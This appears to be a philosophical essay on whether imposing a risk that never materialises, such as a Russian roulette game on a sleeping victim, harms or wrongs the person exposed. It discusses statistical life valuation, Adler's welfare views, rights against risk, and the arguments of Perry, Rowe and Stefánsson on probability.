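Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The current value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. At that rate, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $14.20. If a crash barrier would reduce the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million drivers, the department would count a benefit of $14.2 million and compare it with the cost of the barrier.

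The same rate would put Target's one-in-six chance of death at about $2.4 million. But Target was asleep and would have paid nothing, and neither would Bao, whose lab results wrongly showed that her heart was healthy. Dina, who was healthy but convinced that she had the defect, might have spent all her savings on an operation she didn't need. If the harm of a risk is what people would in fact pay to avoid it, then the risk Bao faced did not harm her, and Dina was greatly harmed even though she was in no danger.

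When the victim is unaware of the risk, the obvious remedy is to ask what someone better informed would pay on their behalf to remove it. Rowe imagines a rational guardian of the victim's interests and argues that if the guardian knew from a perfect predictor that the victim would not be shot, the guardian would pay nothing to remove the risk. Stefánsson replies that if nobody can make such a prediction, we have no reason yet to think that the guardian would refuse to pay.

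Stefánsson seems right about this. A guardian standing by Target's bed ought to pay a great deal to stop the game. But suppose we ask her the next morning what she would pay for the game never to have happened. She cares about Target as much as before, but if she thinks only of Target's welfare, the answer is probably nothing. If Shooter had broken Target's finger instead, she would still pay for that not to have happened. She would also pay to have spared Target an hour of severe pain, even if the pain was over and had left no trace. If the risk itself was a harm, it is strange that she would pay a great deal to prevent it but nothing for it not to have happened.

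The guardian's price also changes with her information. If she knows only that one of the six chambers is loaded, she might pay everything Target owns. If she then looks into the cylinder and sees that the next chamber is empty, she will pay nothing for that round. Target was as safe before she looked as after, so the fall in her price can't measure a gain in Target's welfare.

### Rich people, children and large risks

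Prices for risk also depend on how much money people have. The U.S. Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012 and has since adjusted it for inflation and changes in real income. The income adjustment reflects people's tendency to spend more on safety as they get richer. But it would be odd to conclude that an unnoticed risk harms people more now than it did in 2012 because they earn more.

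The same is true of two people at the same time. A surgeon might pay ten times as much as a hospital cleaner to avoid a given risk, mostly because the surgeon can better afford it, even though death would not be ten times as bad for the surgeon. An agency can avoid this result by using one figure for everybody, as the department does, but that figure is no longer what each person would pay.

Children have no money of their own, so adults have to choose the price of a risk to a child. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator for household goods, issued guidance that valued children's lives at double the adult figure. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) withdrew the guidance, citing Viscusi's objection that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. There may be good arguments for either figure, since a child usually has more years to lose and parents may pay more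 for a child's safety than for their own. But if the harm of a risk were its price, an unnoticed danger to a child would have become half as harmful when the commission withdrew its guidance.

The price someone puts on a risk can also leave out their strongest complaint about it. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, points out that environmental risks often fall on people who get nothing from the activity that causes them. A person who lives near a factory breathes its fumes but may not benefit from what it makes. Regulators nonetheless apply the value of a statistical life to risks of this kind. A worker who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay is paid for the risk, whereas nobody has offered the factory's neighbour anything. Even if both would put the same price on the risk, the neighbour has a complaint that the worker lacks, and the price can't explain that difference.

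Very large risks raise a different problem. Multiplying $14.20 by a million gives $14.2 million for certain death, but few people would agree to die tomorrow for that sum, since they would have almost no time to spend it. Adler notes that a person might demand an infinite amount to accept a policy that she knew would kill her early. Yet she could pay no more than everything she has to prevent it. So the harm of facing near-certain death is small for a poor woman if we measure it by what she would pay to avoid it, but may be unlimited if we measure it by what she would accept as compensation. Anyone who equates the harm with a price has to choose between these amounts, and neither seems to measure how badly off she is.

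The economist and philosopher John Broome, whom Adler quotes, compares this to valuing large losses in roses. No number of roses would compensate people for losing their homes, but that shows only that roses are a poor measure of a home's value, not that the value is infinite. Broome thinks that money is a better measure than roses but still "not long enough to encompass life and death".

In *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, Cooter (2003) argues that because money can't compensate parents for the death of a child, courts should work out damages from how reasonable people respond to the risk of such a loss. This could be a sensible way to put a figure on the death, but it doesn't require that parents have lost anything if their child was in danger and came out unhurt.

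### Whether a useful price shows a loss

Even if we set these difficulties aside and find a price for risk that serves governments well, that price might not measure a harm that people suffer by being exposed. The best evidence for this comes from Adler's reply to another of Broome's objections.

Broome objected to valuing deaths by adding up the prices people put on small risks. Suppose a project will kill exactly one person, and nobody knows who. The more people are exposed, the smaller each person's risk becomes. At some point, perhaps one in ten million, people may stop caring about the risk and ask for no compensation. The total price would then be zero, although someone will still die. The death is equally bad however many people are exposed, so it is hard to see why a sum that depends on that number should measure it.

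Adler answers with a simple model, in which a project exposes 1,000 people and will kill one of them. Each would lose 20 million units of well-being by dying, and a dollar is worth ten units to everybody, so the death is equivalent to a loss of $2 million. To find out how much compensation each person would want beforehand, we have to remember that a dead person can't enjoy the money. The payment does a person good in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the good it does in those cases has to balance the loss in the remaining one:

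999 × 10 × payment = 20,000,000

Each person would therefore ask for about $2,002, and all 1,000 together for about $2,002,000. This is very close to the $2 million that the death costs its victim, so in this model the prices of the risks add up to almost the right value for the death.

Adler admits that the assumptions are very strict. They are that everyone has the same amount to lose, that a dollar does as much good for a rich person as for a poor person, and that people respond to small risks exactly in proportion to their size. Broome doubted the last of these. If we relax these assumptions, the total may be far from the true cost.

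In the model, only death reduces well-being, so the 999 survivors lose nothing by having been at risk. Yet each of them reasonably asks for $2,002 before accepting the risk, as we should expect if death is bad for people and they don't know which of them will die. The price people put on a risk therefore doesn't show that exposure harms them, even when that price is accurate and useful.

If people consistently asked for more than the model predicts, that might be some evidence of a further loss. But they might also ask for more because they expect to be afraid or dislike gambling with large stakes. Adler tentatively concluded that "risk, per se, is not a harm". In Adler's view, being at risk does not lower a person's well-being, at least when the person is unaware of it. Fear can, and Adler thinks analysts should count it separately.

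### Adler's change of view

In the 2003 article, Adler came to a different conclusion. Agencies that regulate threats to life, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, treat an early death as a loss to its victim, and often treat exposure to the danger as a second loss. Adler argued that they are right about the second loss only if they mean Bayesian risk, somebody's subjective probability that a person will die. In his view, frequency risk, the relative frequency of early deaths among similar people, is not a setback to welfare.

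Government agencies often decide how strictly to control a poison partly by looking at the frequency risk to the most exposed individual, a practice the US Supreme Court encouraged in a 1980 case about benzene. Adler concluded that this practice has no normative basis and that agencies should abandon it.

The claim about Bayesian risk needs more explanation, because it matters whose probability we mean. Target had no thoughts about the gun, and it is puzzling how a probability in Shooter's mind could by itself make Target's life go worse.

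Adler takes a narrower view in his 2025 book. Frequency risk still isn't a setback on most theories of well-being, because it is not part of anyone's experience and is not on the usual objective lists of goods. A preference-based theory could count it as a setback, but only for people with unusual preferences. Adler imagines two possible lives for Abby that are the same in length and in everything that happens to her, except that her frequency risk of death is higher in one. It is hard to see why this difference alone would make her prefer the lower-risk life.

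In the book, Bayesian risk lowers a person's well-being only in combination with something else. Her own belief that she might die can be part of a state of fear. Someone else's belief that his action might kill her can, together with certain attitudes towards her, make the action an injury to her dignity. Adler's example is someone who feels contempt for the victim and plays Russian roulette behind the victim's back.

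So Adler still thinks that some risks are harms. But a pure risk involves no fear, so the only possible harm left is the injury to dignity, which is open to the doubts about whether unnoticed disrespect makes anyone worse off. That injury also doesn't support the idea that danger is a present cost, because it depends on Shooter's attitude. If Shooter had felt no contempt and shown no other disrespect, Target's prospects during the round would have been just as bad, but on Adler's account she would not have been harmed.

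### Valuing safety without risk harm

Most of the book is about how governments should choose between policies that reduce the risk of death. Adler proposes that they replace the value of a statistical life with the "social value of risk reduction", meaning the social value of a small reduction in one person's chance of dying. This value depends on the person's age, health, and past and likely future income, among other things. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would measure it by how much the reduction adds to the person's expected lifetime well-being. Reducing the chance of dying this year by one in a thousand gives someone with forty good years left about two more weeks of life on average, and someone with eight good years left about three more days.

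Cost-benefit analysis values a reduction in risk by what the people affected would pay for it. In Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), Adler argues that this can systematically misvalue risk reductions, especially for the poor and the elderly, and that people's protection from lethal risks should not depend on what they can afford. Cost-benefit analysis also takes no account of whether rich or poor people bear a policy's costs. Adler favours prioritarianism, which gives a gain in well-being more weight the worse off its recipient is.

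By default, Adler evaluates policies ex post. The term refers to the order of the calculation, not to waiting to see who dies. An analyst first works out how good each possible outcome would be, given how everyone's life would go in it, and then weights the outcomes by their probabilities. On the ex ante approach, the analyst first values each person's prospects and then adds up those values. The order matters to a prioritarian, but not to a utilitarian who simply adds up expected well-being.

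The ex ante and ex post approaches can disagree when two patients need the only dose of a drug. Suppose the patient who gets it will have a life worth 100 and the other a life worth 0, and suppose we give extra weight to the worse off by adding the square roots of these figures. If the doctor picks one patient, the score is 10 on either approach. If the doctor tosses a coin, one patient will still get 100 and the other 0, so the ex post score is again 10. But on the ex ante approach, each patient has prospects worth 50 before the toss. The square root of 50 is about 7, so the coin toss scores about 14 and is better than picking.

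Anyone who thinks prospects are part of how well off people are should find the ex ante result attractive, because it treats the losing patient's chance as a benefit. The ex post result does not, but someone who accepts it can still favour tossing the coin on grounds of fairness.

Adler's method also gives a government strong reasons to prevent games like Shooter's. Stopping her before she fires would add ten years to Target's expected life, as on the expected-welfare view. A government using the method can count those years in favour of stopping her without implying that Target loses any of them if she fires and the chamber is empty.

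## The view that risk can wrong people without harming them

A government can have good reason to stop Shooter even if her game would leave Target no worse off. But Target also seems to have a complaint of her own against Shooter, and people who hold the outcome view must explain that complaint without saying that the risk harmed her.

### The case for the outcome view

Bowen notes that we speak of a risk "of harm", whereas we might say "of more harm" if we thought that being at risk had already harmed people. This suggests that people don't ordinarily think of exposure to risk as a harm. Bowen doesn't treat the point as decisive, and it isn't, since we also speak of a dread of suffering although dread is itself a way of suffering.

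In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) describes a man who throws a log into the public highway while clearing his land. A passer-by later sees the log in time and doesn't trip. Thomson can find no reason to think that the man harmed the passer-by, or that someone who plays Russian roulette on a person who never finds out harms that person.

People generally prefer a minor harm, such as a bruise, to a small chance of a major one, such as death, but Thomson denies that this preference makes the risk a harm. The prices people put on risks are no better reason to think that a risk is a harm.

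If unnoticed danger made people's lives worse, nobody could tell how well their life had gone without knowing how many distracted drivers had nearly hit them. This isn't absurd, since nobody can be sure that their friends don't secretly despise them either. But people who wonder whether their lives have gone well sometimes worry about what their friends really think, and hardly ever about near misses they never noticed.

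Danger often comes with fear and disruption, which make people worse off, but these depend on what people believe. Thomson calls fear "belief-mediated" distress, meaning that a belief causes it, unlike the pain of a dentist's drill. If Shooter had confessed to a game she never played, Target would have been just as frightened and would have bought the same lock.

Defenders of risk harm may not share these intuitions. But much of their view's appeal is that a harm would explain how Shooter wronged Target. The outcome view is much easier to accept if something else explains the wrong.

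### McCarthy's right against risk

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) argues that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, a claim McCarthy calls the Risk Thesis. If this thesis is true, Shooter infringed Target's right when she pulled the trigger, whether or not there was a bullet in the chamber.

The thesis seems to forbid far too much, since driving to work also puts other people at risk. McCarthy replies that it would do so only if rights were absolute, and that they aren't. Suppose a man needs a drug to save his life, and a neighbour who has plenty of it is away on holiday. The man may take what he needs, but he owes the neighbour compensation. That debt suggests that the neighbour still had a right to the drug and that the man permissibly infringed it. McCarthy takes this argument from Thomson, along with the idea that people may infringe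 a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it.

To apply this to risk, McCarthy measures the burden by expected harm. The greater the burden, the more good it takes to justify imposing it. The ordinary benefits of driving justify its small risks. Speeding needs a better reason, such as a critically injured passenger, and in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

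Someone who holds the outcome view can accept the Risk Thesis, even though McCarthy describes people at risk as "prospectively" worse off, which may sound like the expected-welfare view. The thesis requires only that expected harm limit what others may do, not that a survivor has lost anything.

The thesis also helps explain when people may use force. Rudeness is wrong, but nobody may knock a man down to prevent it. McCarthy suggests that force is permissible only against wrongs that infringe someone's rights, and only if it is proportionate. If Target has a right against being put at risk, that helps explain why a housemate may use force to stop Shooter.

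McCarthy even denies that we have a right not to be harmed separate from the right against risk. If we had both rights, someone who carelessly broke another person's leg would infringe two of them and might owe compensation twice. McCarthy thinks the right against risk is enough, because knowingly harming someone is imposing a risk of harm with a probability of one. This is surprising, because most people would say that the right not to be killed comes first and that the right against risk follows from it.

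### Thomson's doubts

Thomson agrees that the Risk Thesis would be useful if it were true, but doubts that every risk infringes a right. When a man throws a log onto a highway, someone in Hong Kong might still change plans, fly in and trip over it. The Risk Thesis therefore seems to imply that the man infringes the rights of everyone in the universe who could get to that highway. McCarthy accepts that some infringements are trivial, and suspects that this bothers us only because we still half believe that rights are absolute.

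Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives a better reason to worry about the claim that even minute risks infringe rights. Making toast creates a minute risk of a fire that kills a neighbour. If this infringes the neighbour's right, then wanting toast instead of bread is enough to justify infringing a right. Even people who reject absolute rights can think that infringing one should require a stronger justification.

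Thomson considers a weaker claim, the High-Risk Thesis, on which we have a right only against high risks. But it is unclear how high a risk must be to count, or how to measure the risk from the log, which might cause a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. McCarthy's method seems to solve the measurement problem, because we can add up the expected harms.

McCarthy has a different objection to the High-Risk Thesis. A man wants to get rid of a dangerous chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will face a one in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a risk of one in a million. If only the first risk counts as high, the thesis implies that only dumping it in the pond infringes a right, although pouring it into the river would kill one person on average.

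Thomson relies on neither thesis and explains the wrong in Russian roulette without appealing to any right of the victim's. It is wrong to play because it imposes a high risk of harm that nothing in the circumstances justifies. This account is simple and may well be true, but it doesn't explain why Shooter wronged *Target*, as opposed to just acting wrongly. Smith adds that playing Russian roulette on someone has the usual marks of infringing a right, because no amount of pleasure could justify it, others may use force to prevent it, and the state may punish it.

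Thomson's treatment of the log shows why one might not want to appeal to a right. The chance that any given passer-by would be hurt was small, and Thomson thinks throwing the log onto the road was wrong mainly because it was illegal. If the town had set aside a stretch of road where residents could dump debris, the man would have done nothing wrong by throwing his log there, even if someone chose to walk that way every day. This is plausible for logs, but no town could make Shooter's game acceptable by setting aside a street for it.

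Thomson's earlier essay "Imposing Risks" (1986) raises a more radical doubt. According to McCarthy, Thomson did not endorse the view that only an act's actual consequences bear on whether it is permissible, but cautiously suggested that it is hard to fault. On that view, a player whose gun fires may have acted impermissibly when another player who took exactly the same chance did not. Whatever the view's merits elsewhere, it is hard to believe that an empty chamber could make Shooter's game permissible. McCarthy instead assumes that permissibility depends on expected consequences.

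### Explaining risk by the act risked

Even if people have a right against risk, we can ask why they have it. The simplest answer is that killing is wrong. But Shooter didn't kill Target, so it is not obvious how the wrongness of killing can explain what Shooter did wrong.

Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, defend an answer of this kind. They note that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. This seems true whatever makes the act wrong. For example, if it would be wrong to destroy a cave painting that nobody will ever see again, even though its loss would harm no one, it would also be wrong to set off fireworks in the cave. If the painting survives, we can hardly explain why setting them off was wrong by pointing to a harm or a lost option. Parr and Slavny conclude that what makes an act wrong is closely related to what makes it wrong to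 risk that act. Their Separation Objection is that accounts based on harm or autonomy miss this relation.

A defender of risk harm could reply that the account was meant only for risks to people. That is fair, but we would then need separate explanations for the fireworks and the revolver, when the same explanation seems to work for both.

Their other argument, the Determinism Objection, is that accounts based on harm or autonomy cannot explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world. In such a world, Shooter's gun was never going to fire, but her game seems no less wrong. Perry and Rowe also argue from the nature of probability that risk is not a harm.

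Parr and Slavny propose the Buck-Passing Account, which Maheshwari discusses. On this account, when it is wrong to risk doing something to a person, it is wrong because taking the risk raises the probability of the facts that would make the act itself wrong. Killing Target would be wrong because, say, it would take away her future and violate her right to life. Shooter was wrong to play because playing made both of these more likely. On this view, people who take such risks with others act wrongly when they take the risk, even if the bad outcome never happens.

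Maheshwari calls this general approach Unificationism, because it explains what is wrong with risking an act by what is wrong with the act. The alternative, Isolationism, looks for something bad in the exposure itself, such as a frustrated desire or a lost option. Maheshwari gives several reasons to take Unificationism seriously:

- When people explain why it was wrong to play Russian roulette, they say that the player could have killed someone. They mention the death and not any harm of being at risk.
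- If it is wrong to injure someone, it is generally wrong to risk injuring them. If it is permissible to injure someone to save their life, it is also permissible to risk injuring them to save it.
- Worse acts are worse to risk, as with a trap that could kill a walker and one that could only take off her leg.
- A risk is always a risk *of* something, so it would be odd if that something had no part in explaining why the risk matters.

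Someone who thinks that risk is a harm can accept some of this, since the risk of a worse outcome might be a worse harm. Maheshwari replies that it can also be wrong to play with a fake gun that the player believes is real. The victim is in no danger, so danger can't harm him, but it is still wrong to take what seems to be a risk of killing him.

Maheshwari agrees with much of the Buck-Passing Account but thinks it fails as a general explanation. Suppose killing is sometimes wrong partly because of the killer's intention. A man who plays Russian roulette hoping to kill doesn't make it more *likely* that he will have that intention, because he already has it. I think Parr and Slavny can answer this objection. Their account concerns the whole set of facts that would make the killing wrong, and pulling the trigger makes it more likely that all of them will hold together, even if one already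 does.

Maheshwari also objects that risking a wrong just means making it more likely, so the account nearly amounts to the claim that risking is wrong because it is risking. Parr and Slavny admit that the account relies on a basic moral fact that is hard to support by independent argument. That may not be a serious fault, since every explanation stops somewhere, and "she might have killed her" is a reasonable place to stop.

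Maheshwari instead proposes the Simple Account, according to which, when it is wrong to risk killing someone, it is wrong because killing is wrong. Thomson had seemed to rule this out in a 1986 passage that Maheshwari quotes. If the gun doesn't fire, the player doesn't harm the victim, so we can't explain the wrong by the fact that he did, "for there is no such fact". Maheshwari agrees that there is no fact that Shooter wrongly killed Target, but replies that Thomson overlooks the general fact that killing is wrong, which is true whether or not anyone dies. We judge failed attempts in the same way. A would-be poisoner who mistakes sugar for arsenic acts wrongly because murder is wrong, even though he murders nobody.

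This answers Thomson, but it leaves much unexplained. Killing is also wrong on nights when Shooter stays in bed, so the fact that killing is wrong can't explain what was wrong on this night unless we add, as the Buck-Passing Account does, that Shooter risked killing someone. The Simple Account also doesn't explain which risks are wrong, only why a risk is wrong once we know that it is. Killing is equally wrong whether the revolver has six chambers or a million, and pedestrians can die even when people drive carefully.

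Maheshwari points out that unificationism is compatible with risk harm. Shooter's game could be wrong both because killing is wrong and because the risk itself harmed Target. But if the first explanation is good enough, we no longer need a harm to explain the wrong, which removes one of the main reasons for believing in risk harm.

### What a right against risk protects

Many philosophers think people have rights because rights protect their interests. If a pure risk sets back no interest, it is unclear what a right against it could protect.

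On the simplest account, the right against having risks imposed on us protects our interest in not being harmed. Maheshwari notes that McCarthy and Bowen both base the right on this interest. Suppose a landlord disconnects the smoke alarm for a week, and there is no fire. He has still breached a duty to his tenants that exists to protect their lives. The duty would be of little use if it applied only in weeks when a fire breaks out, since nobody knows in advance which weeks those are.

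A critic might say that this explains why we should have a rule about smoke alarms but not how breaking it wronged these tenants in a week without a fire. Those who think the landlord wronged them can reply that tenants are entitled to have him consider their lives when he decides what to do, and he has to decide before he knows what will happen. Bowen mentions a view that fits this reply, that people's rights depend on what the evidence supports. On that view, Shooter violated Target's right even though the chamber was empty, because, given the evidence, she had a one-in-six chance of killing Target and nothing worthwhile to gain.

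Bowen also sketches a more novel answer that doesn't depend on evidence, using an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone may both stay where they are, but a breath of wind would dislodge only the second. Bowen suggests that people have a right to be secure like the first ball, so that others could not easily have harmed them. Shooter made Target's survival precarious, like the second ball's position.

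Bowen proposes that a person has a right that someone act in a certain way only if, in at least one close possible world, failing to act that way would leave her worse off by enough to put the other person under a duty. A close possible world is a way things could easily have gone. This Safety Condition connects the right to Target's interests without implying that Shooter damaged any of them.

Bowen's view resembles Lazar's view that people have an interest in security, except that Bowen denies that safety is part of well-being. Bowen thinks it matters that a person's well-being is safely protected, but argues that this protection can't be part of the well-being it protects, because the definition of well-being would then refer to itself. Hurd found a similar circularity in the idea that a risk of a wrong is a wrong.

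The Safety Condition works well for Roulette but less well for Maheshwari's fake gun. If the house contains no real revolver, Target could not easily have died, and Shooter's game apparently violated no right of this kind. But the two games were exactly alike to Shooter, and many people will think she wronged Target equally in both. They should probably prefer the answer that appeals to evidence. One could instead say that, with the fake gun, Shooter only showed how little she cared about Target.

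### Stringency and self-defence without risk harm

The outcome view must also explain, without appealing to harm, why Target's right is so weighty. Thomson's Aggravation Principle, like other theories that tie a right's weight to the harm of ignoring it, can't explain this if Shooter did no harm. It wouldn't help if Target found out and was terrified, because Thomson excludes distress that comes from the victim's beliefs. In Thomson's example, a judge pinches a young lawyer's nose. The lawyer's right against this would be no less weighty if he had taught himself not to feel insulted.

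The obvious substitute is expected harm, as in McCarthy's theory. A one-in-six chance of losing sixty years is an enormous burden to impose for fun, so Target's right is very stringent on this measure. But if the revolver had a million chambers, the expected loss would be about half an hour, and her right against the game would still seem stringent.

McCarthy notes that someone who takes a Sunday drive for pleasure may impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on a man who lives by the road, and this is clearly permissible. Playing Russian roulette on him with a million chambers, for the same amount of pleasure, seems impermissible. McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in intention, because the player means to put the man at risk, whereas the driver merely foresees it. Smith offers a good counterexample. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he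 plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He has no wish to endanger anybody, but playing for toast is hardly any better than playing for pleasure.

The same problem affects self-defence. McCarthy allows force proportional to the size of the risk against someone who is impermissibly infringing a right. This deals with Bowen's worry that Shooter might be entitled to fight back against Target's rescuer. The rescuer is preventing a violation of Target's right whether or not the gun would have fired. But if the gun has a million chambers, it seems excessive to break Shooter's arm to save Target half an hour of expected life. Smith is inclined to think that even extreme force would be justified.

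If Smith is right, expected harm can't be the whole measure. The size of the threatened harm can't be the measure on its own either, because a toaster fire could also kill someone, and nobody may break a neighbour's arm to stop him from making toast. The outcome view doesn't settle what the right measure is. A view on which exposure is a harm that shrinks with the odds has the same problem, because that harm would be tiny too.

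Expected harm better explains cases in which the rescuer knows more than Shooter does. Suppose the rescuer has seen that the next chamber is empty. She may still take the revolver away, but it would be hard to justify breaking Shooter's arm to protect someone she knows is safe.

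## What kind of probability could harm anyone

A rescuer who has looked inside the revolver puts Target's chance of being shot at zero. Shooter, who hasn't looked, puts it at one in six. Neither is mistaken, since each is going by what she knows. Usually we don't need to choose between these estimates. But anyone who thinks the risk made Target worse off has to say which probability did so, because how well off Target is can't depend on whose estimate we use.

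### Perry's argument

Perry argued in 1995 that no kind of probability will do, and returned to the relation between risk and harm in a 2007 chapter. The argument makes use of determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, go through the 1995 version, which runs roughly as follows:

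1. The probability involved in a risk is either evidential or objective.
2. Suppose the evidence made it reasonable to put the chance of an injury at 0.25, but the objective chance was zero. We would say that there had seemed to be a risk and wasn't one, and we wouldn't think that anyone had suffered harm. So if exposure to risk is a harm, the risk must be objective.
3. An objective probability is a relative frequency, here the share of acts of a given kind that cause harm.
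4. Every act is of many kinds, and the frequency differs from one kind to another. If determinism is true, there is always a kind narrow enough for the frequency to be exactly zero or one.
5. None of these kinds is the correct one. In practice we use the narrowest for which we have reasonably accurate figures, which depends on how much we know.
6. Whether someone has suffered a harm doesn't depend on how much we know.
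7. So exposure to a risk is not in itself a harm.

Roulette illustrates the fourth step, because two descriptions of what Shooter did are both true. She pulled the trigger of a revolver with one cartridge in six chambers, and about one in six such pulls fires a bullet. She also pulled the trigger of a revolver with an empty chamber under the hammer, and such pulls never fire a bullet. Tort lawyers face the same problem when they ask what someone could have foreseen. In the review for JOTWELL, Simons mentions a subway employee who pushes a passenger onto a train, injuring somebody a long way down the platform. The injury sounds wildly improbable until we add that the passenger was carrying dynamite.

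Handfield and Pisciotta quote Perry's remark that there is "nothing magical" about the reference class we end up using. Suppose five per cent of the workers who handle a certain solvent develop cancer from it. Twenty years later, doctors discover that the solvent causes cancer in everyone with a rare gene and in nobody else. A worker without the gene was never in danger of getting cancer from it. If her five per cent risk had been a harm, the doctors' discovery would seem to have undone that harm.

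Discoveries can change our minds about ordinary harms too. An X-ray may show that an ankle everyone thought was broken is only bruised, and nobody concludes that broken bones aren't harms. But if the ankle is broken, learning more won't make the break disappear. If determinism is true, learning more about a risk narrows the reference class until only the actual outcome is left, and with a pure risk the outcome is always that nothing happened. Anyone who thinks the risk was a harm must therefore stop before all the facts are in, and it is hard to see why they should stop at one point rather than another. Handfield and Pisciotta agree with Perry that risk is not a harm, but don't think this argument shows that the opposing view is incoherent. That seems fair, since someone could say that Target suffered a harm relative to one description of the game and none relative to another, though no other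 harm seems to work like this.

In Roulette, the argument doesn't need determinism. Once the cylinder has stopped, either there is a cartridge in line with the barrel or there isn't. If there was ever a real chance of one in six, it existed only while the cylinder was turning. If Shooter spun it in the kitchen and then walked upstairs, that chance was gone before she reached the bedroom, so Target was never exposed to it.

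Many physicists think that radioactive decay is truly undetermined. Suppose Shooter had rigged a gun to fire if a certain atom decayed within a minute, and the chance of this was one in six. No narrower description would turn that chance into zero, so Perry's fourth step fails here. If an objective probability can ever harm anyone, it should do so in this case. But then the rigged gun would harm a sleeper and the revolver would not, which is hard to believe when most people would be equally anxious to avoid both games. If we want to treat the two sleepers alike, we must say either that neither was harmed or that a risk can be harmful even when the outcome is already fixed.

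By 2003, Perry had qualified the argument. Perry had earlier claimed that "the peculiar epistemic character of risk" stops exposure from being a harm in itself. The later claim, about core interests, would also cover the radioactive gun, since even a real chance of death would set back only the derived interest in not being at risk. Perry adds that we could keep deriving interests of higher and higher order, and that the more abstract they get, the less inclined we are to call a setback to them harm. This argument relies more on intuition than the one about reference classes. It is useful mainly because it requires defenders of risk harm to show that the interest in not being at risk matters in the same way as the interest in not being hurt.

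### A gun loaded with a blank

Rowe argues separately against the view that subjective risks are harms and the view that objective risks are. In Russian Roulette Aggressor, Adam is sitting on a park bench when Beth, whom he hasn't noticed, aims a six-shooter at him, intending to kill him. She has loaded one cartridge, which she reasonably believes is live, but it is a blank. She pulls the trigger, thinking that she has a one-in-six chance of killing him. The gun doesn't go off, and Adam would have been unhurt if it had.

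Rowe thinks that Beth clearly acted wrongly, but that the risk existed only in her mind as a credence, or degree of confidence, and "a credence itself cannot plausibly set back anything". To set back Adam's interests, the risk itself would have to interfere with them, and Rowe thinks it can't. Rowe calls this the Interference Objection.

This would be too strong as a general claim about other people's states of mind. Stefánsson remarks that Adam may have a legitimate interest in Beth's loving him, though her love would exist only in her mind. But Adam's interest in being safe, unlike an interest in being loved, is not an interest in Beth's state of mind. The danger from her gun would have been the same whether she had been certain of killing him or had known about the blank. He may also have an interest in nobody's wanting him dead, but Beth set back that interest by wanting him dead, whatever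 she thought her chances of killing him were.

Rowe aims the objection mainly at Oberdiek, who holds that a risk harms people by making their options unsafe. Oberdiek could reply that the interest in having options is non-material, so nothing has to come into contact with it. Rowe answers that a trap makes a path worse, whereas Beth's belief did nothing to the bench. If Adam had seen the gun, the bench might have seemed unsafe to him, but any fear would have come from seeing the gun, and the risk would no longer have been pure.

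Rowe is right about the bench, but it is a little unfair to say that Oberdiek's risks exist only in the mind of the person who imposes them. Oberdiek relies on the evidence a reasonable person would use, and some of that evidence exists outside the mind, such as a label on the box saying the cartridges are live. The objection can be adjusted to allow for this, since a misleading label doesn't make a bench dangerous any more than a mistaken belief does.

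### Deadly Bingo

An objective risk doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so Rowe uses a different case for it. In Deadly Bingo, Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls. The machine is connected to a loaded gun that points at Adam and will fire if ball number 13 is drawn. Adam again knows nothing about it.

Rowe asks when the harm to Adam is supposed to begin. The only plausible answer is when Beth presses the start button and the balls begin to tumble. Nothing can happen while she is still setting up the machine, and once it draws a ball, the outcome is settled and there is no longer a risk.

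This seems a good answer, and so far the question about timing poses little problem. Rowe's case against it depends on a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work in the machine and can tell that ball 13 won't come up. The predictor doesn't touch the machine, so the objective risk is unchanged. Yet Rowe thinks the tumbling balls affect Adam's interests no more than a gun that is certainly empty, which is why the guardian who knows of the prediction would pay nothing to stop them. Someone might reply that real people can't make such predictions, and that our ignorance makes the risk harmful. Rowe answers that this reply goes back to a subjective risk.

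Perry doubts that there is any one correct figure for the risk, whereas Rowe accepts the one-in-twenty figure but denies that it makes any difference to Adam. In a note, Rowe assumes that objective chances can exist even in a deterministic world, as some philosophers of science believe. On that assumption, ball 13 really does have a one-in-twenty chance of coming up, although the predictor knows it won't.

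The guardian example isn't conclusive. Finkelstein, who holds that being at risk is bad in itself, should say that the guardian would pay a little even after hearing the prediction, just as she might pay to spare Adam a mild headache. Rowe has no proof that this reply is wrong. But it implies that a sensible guardian would spend Adam's money to stop balls from tumbling in a machine that she knows won't hurt him, which few people will find plausible.

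### Stefánsson's ideal reasoner

Stefánsson replies that Rowe has used the wrong kind of objective probability. Following the philosopher Richard Bradley, Stefánsson takes an objective probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible about the relevant facts. No such reasoner has to exist, because the probability is the best judgement anyone could make given the facts. This definition also seems to avoid the problem of reference classes, because the reasoner takes account of every relevant fact and doesn't have to choose among descriptions.

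Stefánsson thinks that a risk of this kind can interfere with people's interests. Facts outside anyone's mind determine the risk, just as they determine the temperature. A very hot day can make it unsafe for a woman to go running even if she hasn't checked the temperature. Similarly, a high risk of a heart attack can set back her interest in safety without her knowing.

Heat makes running unsafe by making heatstroke more likely, so the comparison shows that a fact nobody has noticed can put a runner at risk. It doesn't show whether being at risk harms a runner who comes home feeling well.

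Stefánsson says that Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, provided that this creates an objective probability above zero that ball 13 will come up. He grants that if a perfect predictor can be certain that another ball will come up, then the best possible judgement is that ball 13 has no chance. But Adam then faces no objective risk, so the example can't show that risks are harmless.

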